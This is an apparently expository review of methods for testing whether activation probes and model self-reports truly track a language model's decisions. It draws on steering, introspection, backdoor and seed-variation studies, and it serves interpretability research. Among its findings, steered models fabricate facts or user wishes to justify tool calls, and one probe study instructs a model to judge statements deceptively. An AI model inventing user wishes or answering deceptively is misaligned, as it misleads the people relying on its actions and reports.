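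In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, the steering vector is $v = (1, 0)$, and the probe is $w = (0, 1)$. The next layer adds half of the first number to the second. A steering dose of 4 changes $(0, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$, which doesn't affect the probe's score, but the next layer changes this to $(4, 2)$, and the score rises by 2. This would happen even if the numbers had nothing to do with tool calls. The experimenter could remove the average effect of steering at the later layer, but if steering changed most of the decisions, this would also remove much of the evidence for those changes.

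A probe trained on steered and unsteered runs could do very well just by recognising that steering had taken place, because later layers respond to steering in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes features in Gemma 3 27B, in the layers soon after the steered one, that respond to added vectors in many different directions. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an experimenter had altered a model's activations. Their held-out accuracy was 95.8% for one model and 75.0% for another. At the last layer before the model answered, the probes made no held-out errors.

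### Steering the choice to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered a choice much like the one in the weather example. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they act. Each prompt came from the When2Call or BFCL benchmark and contained a request and a list of tools. A linear probe on the activation just before the reasoning began predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three.

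The prompt could explain much of this, as with other probes that read activations before the reasoning. The BFCL prompts came from two sets, one in which the tools did not suit the request and one in which a tool call would solve the task. Someone who read only the text could often tell which set a prompt came from.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether this early signal affects the decision. They calculated the difference of means from the activations before the reasoning, and added or subtracted it on 100 held-out prompts for each condition. They tried to induce calls on prompts where the unsteered model had not called a tool, and to suppress calls on prompts where it had. The table shows how often the decision changed at the largest dose.

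| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned first, and the reasoning usually changed to fit the new action. One user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play the song. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. In an example of suppression, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The steered model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, and eventually asked for more information instead of searching.

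GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call prompts where steering had induced Qwen to call a tool. In 53 of these, the steered model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. When steering suppressed Qwen's calls on the same benchmark, the most common change was longer and more hesitant reasoning.

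Unlike the probe's score, these results show that the difference between the two classes of activation can influence the decision. An unrelated vector of similar size, taken from a true-or-false task, never changed a decision, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

These results do not show that the model had already decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every step of its reply, so it may have taken effect during the reasoning or at the moment of the call. Adding it only at the last prompt token would be a better test. The doses were also large. By their formula, a dose of 12 moves the activation by twelve times the average difference between the two classes, which may put it well outside the range the model normally produces.

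The vector might also represent an input feature, such as whether one of the tools suits the request. If the model uses this feature to decide, increasing it would lead to more tool calls even if the activation contained no decision yet. The "Baby Shark" example fits this explanation, since the steered model treated the volume control as if it could fulfill the request.

### Why comparing flips with failures is not enough

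Comparing prompts steered at the same dose seems to be an easy way around the circularity. At the largest dose, Qwen switched to a tool call on 62 of its 100 When2Call prompts and did not on the other 38. All 100 received the same vector, so steering shifted a linear probe's score at that layer equally in both groups. If the probe still distinguished the groups, the added vector could not be the reason.

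But every activation in this comparison comes from the steered model, so the comparison again varies the prompt within a single model. Even without steering, Qwen wrote an average of 420 tokens of reasoning on the prompts that later flipped and 158 on those that resisted. The prompts that flipped were presumably less clear-cut, so a probe that detected only how clear-cut a request was could predict which ones would flip. GLM's induced calls on BFCL were an exception, averaging 716 and 709 tokens, but prompts that take equally long to reason about can still differ in other ways.

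### Which features change the answer

A direction that influences behaviour may contain some parts that affect the answer and others that mostly affect the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements with instructions to judge them deceptively, and used an existing probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the activation just before the answer into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

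They then removed features by subtracting them from the activation. Like steering, this matched-input intervention leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. An experimenter who looked only at the probe would therefore have misidentified which features mattered most to the model.

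A further comparison makes the result less tidy. Each row of the table shows the effect of removing 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with the probe and strongly active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the third row changed both the probe's output and the model's answers the most. So features that a probe uses can also influence behaviour, but alignment alone is a poor way to find them because it ignores how active each feature is. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, which confirms that the direction affects behaviour.

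The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Most of the evidence comes from one layer of one model. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

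### Several vectors for the same decision

A stronger experiment would use several unrelated vectors that all make the model call the tool. One might come from the difference of means, another from training a vector directly to produce tool calls, and a third from a concept such as recent news, if steering towards it made the model look things up. The experimenter would also add random vectors of equal size that leave the decision unchanged, and would train the probe only on unsteered runs so that it could not learn to recognise steering.

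For a prompt that the model normally answers directly, the two explanations predict different scores:

| Run | Model's action | Probe detects the decision | Probe detects steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | answers directly | low | low |
| Any vector that induces a call | calls the tool | high | high |
| Random vector of equal size | answers directly | low | high |

She should repeat this with prompts that normally lead to a call and vectors that suppress it. A probe for the decision should then score high without steering and low with it, while a probe for steering would do the reverse.

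Using several vectors also protects against a probe that happens to align with one of them. This protection is weaker if the vectors resemble one another. It fails for a difference of means calculated from the probe's own training labels, because that vector is bound to raise the score. The experimenter should leave that vector out of the main test or use it only for comparison. The number of independent vectors limits the strength of the evidence, as the number of held-out models does in an experiment with fine-tuned models.

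Random vectors may disturb the model less than chosen vectors of the same size. Ferrara therefore tried to find random vectors that disrupted the model's later processing as much as the chosen ones did, but managed a proper match for only one of eight models. Even with a perfect match, all the successful vectors might work by making the model treat an unsuitable tool as suitable. The probe could then be detecting this judgement about the request instead of the decision that follows from it.

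### Asking the model whether it has been steered

Researchers can ask a model to report on its own activations instead of reading them with a separate probe. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic first announced the experiments in October 2025 under the title *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. On injection trials, Lindsey added this vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. Control trials used the same prompt and weights but no vector, which makes this a matched-input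 test.

Steering towards bread also makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that it had been steered. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name and then named the concept correctly.

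Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Counting successful reports as positive predictions gives an AUROC of only 0.60, because an injection trial scores higher than a control 20% of the time and ties with it otherwise. A positive report was strong evidence of an injection, but the model missed most injections.

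The concept vectors did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

In this experiment, the label records whether Lindsey altered the activations, so the model is asked to recognise which of the two runs it is in. That difference between runs is model identity, the confound that a probe for a decision has to avoid. A correct report shows that some information about the injection reached the model's answer, but not that the model can report its own decisions.

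Later studies found similar behaviour in some open models:

| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

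Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injection without knowing its content. They used 821 concepts and report their rates by layer, so the first two rows of the table show the best layers. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about 75% of the time. When they steered Qwen during the prompt but not the reply, it detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the vectors were added at the middle and later layers. So some of the correct names were probably a direct effect of steering on the reply. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself, so its reports at those layers were not evidence of introspection.

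Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured the direct effect of steering by changing the question. They showed Gemma a blank image and injected the same vectors, but asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the exact concept on 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. Steering alone cannot explain that difference. The other five models named concepts no more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word, but one of them could not follow the first-word prompt.

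A model's activations can contain information about an injection that the model fails to report. In Ferrara's study, eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones (combined AUROC 0.5007), although linear probes could detect the alterations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection while its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting one. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives.

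A model that correctly reports an injection may be detecting only that its state is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added trials without steering in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injection trials from ordinary controls, but they often reported an injection on the new trials too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. A probe said to detect steering needs the same test, because it may respond to any unusual state, including one produced by the prompt.

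## Separately trained models: different seeds and different families

In the backdoor and steering experiments, the experimenters created the difference in behaviour themselves, and a probe could detect traces of their intervention. Models also come to behave differently by accident, because training involves random choices. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce models that answer the same prompt differently, and models from different developers differ even more. Experimenters can compare such models on identical prompts without training any of them to misbehave.

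### What a different seed changes

A training program typically uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a new seed gives different initial weights and a different order of examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the random seed matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

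On new examples from the same source, the copies behaved similarly. Their accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap between two sentences. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will predict that it does if it treats a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so the one a copy reaches depends on the random choices. Two models with the same score on familiar data can therefore behave very differently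 on other data.

An experimenter could use either dataset for a matched-input comparison, but on the swapped sentences model identity largely predicts the behaviour, because a copy that relies on word overlap gives the wrong answer nearly every time. On MNLI, two copies disagree on only about 677 of the 9,815 examples. Their accuracies differ by at most 1.2 percentage points, or 118 examples, so neither copy can be right much more often than the other when they disagree. If the behaviour of interest is a correct answer, these disagreements come close to a crossed design without the experimenter having to construct one.

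### What the experimenter gains and loses

Models that differ only in their seeds are all trained on the same examples. The models that show the behaviour were therefore not deliberately trained differently from those that do not, and neither group had more training on any topic, as can happen with fine-tuning.

Accidental differences between models can still correlate with the behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the 100 BERTs fall into the same two groups whether sorted by success on the word-overlap sentences or by loss basin. A loss basin is a region of possible weights in which the model's error stays low. A classifier that recognised a copy's basin could predict how that copy would treat swapped sentences in general, without detecting its decision about any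 particular sentence.

A probe can still recognise individual models, so the experimenter needs enough training runs to keep some out of the probe's training data. These runs take little compute with small models, but a second run of a large language model may take as much as the first.

The main disadvantage of separately trained models is that the numbers in their activations do not correspond. Nothing in training fixes the order of the numbers in an activation. If someone swapped two of them throughout a model and rearranged the weights to match, the model would compute the same outputs. A model with $n$ numbers in each activation therefore has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Suppose model A represents an upcoming tool call as $(3, 0)$ and model B represents it as $(0, 3)$. The probe $w = (1, 0)$ gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 0, although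 both are about to call the tool.

The copies of BERT probably avoided most of this problem because they started from the same pretrained weights. Models trained from scratch don't share a starting point, and models from different families may not even have activations of the same length.

One solution is to learn a translation between the two models. The experimenter could find the matrix $M$ that minimises

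$$\sum_{x}\left\lVert M\,h(x, B) - h(x, A)\right\rVert^2$$

over a set of prompts, then apply A's probe to B's translated activations. She should choose prompts unrelated to the behaviour. If she fitted $M$ on prompts where the models decide differently, the best translation would make their activations look alike in spite of that difference.

She could also train a separate probe for each model, but this gives up the design's main advantage. Each probe uses only one model's activations, so the prompt could explain its success. The only evidence comes from comparing the probes' scores.

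Another option is to measure something that does not depend on the order of the numbers in the activations. Attention weights are a good candidate because they refer to positions in the text, which are the same for every model that splits the text into the same tokens.

### Predicting a model's rule from ordinary inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used attention in this way. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ characters of a string with $n$ characters. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

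- *Equal-Count*: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, so $o(n) = c(n)$.
- *Nested*: in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner, so $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$.

Every training string satisfied both the Equal-Count and Nested rules, like `(())`, or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings such as `())(`, which satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested.

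Sixty-six models followed Equal-Count on every one of these strings, and three followed Nested on every one. Many others fell in between. Eighteen single-layer models answered according to the first bracket alone. They could not have been using this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the false ones. The models also differed in depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but in some cases changing only the seed for the initial weights or only the seed for the data order changed a model's answers on more than 90% of the test strings.

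Li and colleagues used a model's attention weights to predict which rule it would follow. They examined each attention head's weights from the last token, where the model gives its answer. Some heads gave the positions that violate the Nested condition consistently more attention than all the others, or consistently less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that any model with such a head would follow Nested.

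Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed Nested on most of the test strings. The method identified 68% of the models that did so. All the models processed the same ordinary strings and gave almost identical answers to them, so neither the input nor the coming output can explain the prediction. However, Li and colleagues predicted each model's general tendency, not its decision on a particular string.

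Depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule a model learned, so a measure of attention might predict the rule by indirectly reflecting these training settings. Li and colleagues checked this by predicting the rules of models they had not used for fitting.

| Basis of the prediction | AUROC, models split at random | AUROC, unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
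| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With random splits, the settings alone would have predicted the rule better than attention did. The last column is more informative, because each group of held-out models shares one depth and one weight decay. The models in a group differ only in seed and width, and width had no significant effect on the rule. Attention still predicted the rule moderately well, so it contains information about chance differences between runs.

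In a second task, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. They shared one architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds. The training sentences did not show whether a model should move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

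When models differ only in seed, their attention heads give a real but modest signal of whether they will apply the correct rule. Li and colleagues looked for heads that concentrated on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences, and found at least one in 59 of 79 models. Of these 59, 76% mostly applied the correct rule to new sentences, and these models made up 85% of all that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models applied the correct rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for predicting it only for models with such a head. A separate test on held-out models, with a slightly different definition of success, gave an AUROC of 0.76.

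### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket models help produce the Nested rule. They replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention, which gives all earlier tokens equal weight, and counted how often each model still followed Nested on the test strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more attention to the violating positions, and models with these heads followed Nested less often after the change. Other heads did so only when the last bracket was itself a violation, and otherwise gave more attention to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed Nested *more* often once the pattern was removed. The second pattern had predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though it made the model follow the rule less consistently. Changing one head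 at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

This finding depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the heads. They used attention on the test strings, and a head can behave differently on ordinary strings. When they sorted the heads by attention on ordinary strings, as they had for the main predictions, removing the pattern usually made models follow Nested less often, whichever type of head they had. So a pattern that correlates with a rule can suppress it, but the patterns used for the main predictions mostly did not. In the question task, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns changed the rate of correct questions by less than one percentage point on average.

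A probe can therefore help predict a behaviour using an activation pattern that doesn't cause it. If a developer trained the model until that pattern disappeared, the behaviour might stay the same or even become stronger.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with negative results from interventions. Uniform attention reduced the bracket models' accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the test strings. A researcher who tested the heads only on ordinary strings might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

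### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers comparing models from different families have mostly asked whether a model's own internal states predict its behaviour better than another model's do. Philosophers call a person's special knowledge of their own mind "privileged access". *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the term to language models and argues that a model with such access should describe its own state better than another model given the same external information.

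Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence for privileged access. They asked models about hypothetical prompts, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and did not let them reason in writing first. The models did poorly, so they fine-tuned each one on its own past behaviour. They also fine-tuned other models on the same data about that model's behaviour.

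| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

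In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. They never told it about the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is close to a matched-input test limited to prompts where the original and fine-tuned models disagree, but it uses the model's own prediction instead of a probe.

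Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would write, then extracts the property it was asked about. If so, a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from running the same model, and a second copy of Llama would predict Llama just as well. The advantage disappeared on some tasks. Llama predicted whether it would give in to a hint or a challenge from the user with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. No model could predict features of its longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

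*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. In its tests without fine-tuning, a model's judgements about sentences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

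Much of the dispute concerns whether models can predict that they will answer a question correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from exam questions alone, which ones each model would get right. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The AUROCs are more informative than these accuracies, because Llama answers about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

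| Model whose correctness is predicted | AUROC of Llama's predictions | AUROC of Qwen's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Qwen made better predictions about both models, which supports Xiao and colleagues' view that general ability matters more than self-knowledge. But its lead was 0.031 when predicting itself and only 0.006 when predicting Llama. The difference between these leads, 0.025, is an interaction contrast like the one for backdoors, so it removes any general superiority of one predictor. The same calculation gives 0.018 and 0.010 for two pairs of smaller models. With about 3,500 test questions, contrasts this small could be noise, but all three suggest a slight advantage for self-prediction. Xiao and colleagues would not have found this by asking only whether each model was its own best predictor.

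*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) compared a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations with a classifier based on a sentence encoder of only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder contains very little knowledge of the world, but it can recognise the topic and type of a question. Across six datasets, the classifier predicted which questions Llama would answer correctly with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it scored 0.826 and the probe scored 0.888, so the question alone explained most of the probe's success.

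When the test questions came from subject areas absent from the training data, the encoder's score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The gap between them doubled to about 0.13. Seo and colleagues interpret this gap as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But a small encoder is a weak baseline, and another large language model might have closed the gap by recognising which facts are obscure.

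### Testing only where the models disagree

Xiao and colleagues ran their comparisons on all the questions, including the large majority on which two models are both right or both wrong. Such agreement can hide privileged access, so for each pair of models, Ashuach and colleagues also tested their correctness probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Their study used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read each model's activation at the last token of the question, in every fifth layer. As another baseline, they trained probes on an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, which encodes sentences but does not answer questions.

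On the full sets of factual questions, Gemma was the only model whose own activations predicted its success better than other models' activations did. This was weak evidence of self-knowledge, because Gemma's activations were usually also better than those of other outside models at predicting Llama's and Qwen's success. In mathematics, no model's own activations had an advantage, even over the embedding model.

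On the disagreement subsets, however, a model's own activations gave significantly better predictions than those of either other model, for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. They still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network, which would fit a signal that appears as the model retrieves facts from memory.

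Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is not a difference of five points in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score,

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}.$$

The table gives the actual differences in AUROC, averaged over layers, from a version of the analysis with the larger Qwen-3-32B added to the comparison models.

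| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |

Seven of the nine factual differences remained statistically significant in this version. Combining each difference with the corresponding percentage gives approximate AUROCs on the factual disagreements of 0.48 to 0.56 for the probes on other models and 0.50 to 0.57 for the probes on the model's own activations. At the best layer, the probes on the model's own activations reached about 0.53 to 0.59. Even with privileged access, these probes would be of little use for predicting which of two disagreeing models is right.

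Correctness is also an awkward example of a decision. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a composer has usually not chosen to be wrong, so the activation may reflect whether the model has learned the fact rather than what it will do.

### Whether the advantage is inflated

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could predict one model's result by inverting the other's. But a probe trained on all the questions to predict Llama's success from Gemma's activations learns that the two models usually succeed on the same questions, which is always wrong on the disagreement subset.

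Suppose that Llama and Gemma are both right on 40 questions out of 100 and both wrong on 40. Llama alone is right on 10, and Gemma alone is right on the other 10. Suppose also that Gemma's activations show perfectly whether Gemma will be right, while Llama's contain no information about which of the 20 disagreements Llama will get right. A probe on Gemma's activations can predict that Llama will be right whenever Gemma will be. This prediction is correct on 80 of the 100 questions, so training will favour it. On the 20 disagreements, it is always wrong and the probe's AUROC is 0. The probe on Llama's activations has an AUROC of 0.5 there, so it appears to have a large advantage, but that advantage comes entirely from what Gemma's activations contain about Gemma.

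Even if this objection is right, the models' activations must differ in some way. If both models' activations made the same features of the question equally easy to read, the two probes would learn the same rule and perform equally well on the disagreements. Comparing each model with the better of two other models also helps, because all three could show an advantage only if at least two models' activations had information about their own model. If only Gemma's did, the probe on Qwen would do as well as the probe on Llama, and Llama would show no advantage.

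The objection mainly affects how large the advantage is and which models have it. The recovered scores show no strong reversal, since the probes on other models scored near 0.5. A weaker effect is harder to rule out. For example, a probe on Gemma might score 0.53 by detecting topics that suit Llama, then lose 0.03 because it also responds to signs that Gemma itself will succeed. A loss of that size would account for nearly all the differences in the table.

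The embedding model could settle this, because it doesn't answer questions and so has no success of its own that could skew a probe's results. But Ashuach and colleagues define each disagreement subset using two models that both give answers, and they compare the embedding model with the others only on the full sets of questions. On the full sets, the models' own activations predicted success on factual questions slightly better than the embedding model's did. Other language models' activations did about as well as the models' own in two cases out of three, so the embedding model may represent factual questions less usefully. It would be straightforward to test it on the questions where Llama and Gemma disagree.

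The null result in mathematics is only a partial answer. Models usually agree on mathematics problems too, so a probe could learn the same misleading association there, yet no advantage appeared. Testing on disagreements therefore does not automatically produce an advantage. However, the association can mislead a probe only if the activations already show whether the other model will succeed. In mathematics, the models write long solutions after the probe reads the activation, so the activation may contain no information about their success beyond the difficulty of the problem. If so, there would be nothing to reverse in mathematics, and the factual advantage could still be inflated.

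In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that disagreements are harder questions on which activations behave unusually. They reply that difficulty should harm all the probes about equally, whereas the probes on other models got much worse and the probes on the model's own activations kept an advantage. This reasonably answers the concern about difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a reversed signal, which would also harm the probes on other models more.

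A better test would use equal numbers of questions that both models get right, that only Llama gets right, that only Gemma gets right, and that neither gets right. In such a sample, Llama is right on half of the questions that Gemma gets right and half of those that Gemma gets wrong. Detecting Gemma's success would neither help nor harm a probe that predicts Llama's, so the experimenter could both train and test on questions chosen this way. Gemma and Llama disagree on 1,588 of the roughly 10,000 TriviaQA questions. If those disagreements divide evenly, the balanced sample could contain as many as 3,176 questions.
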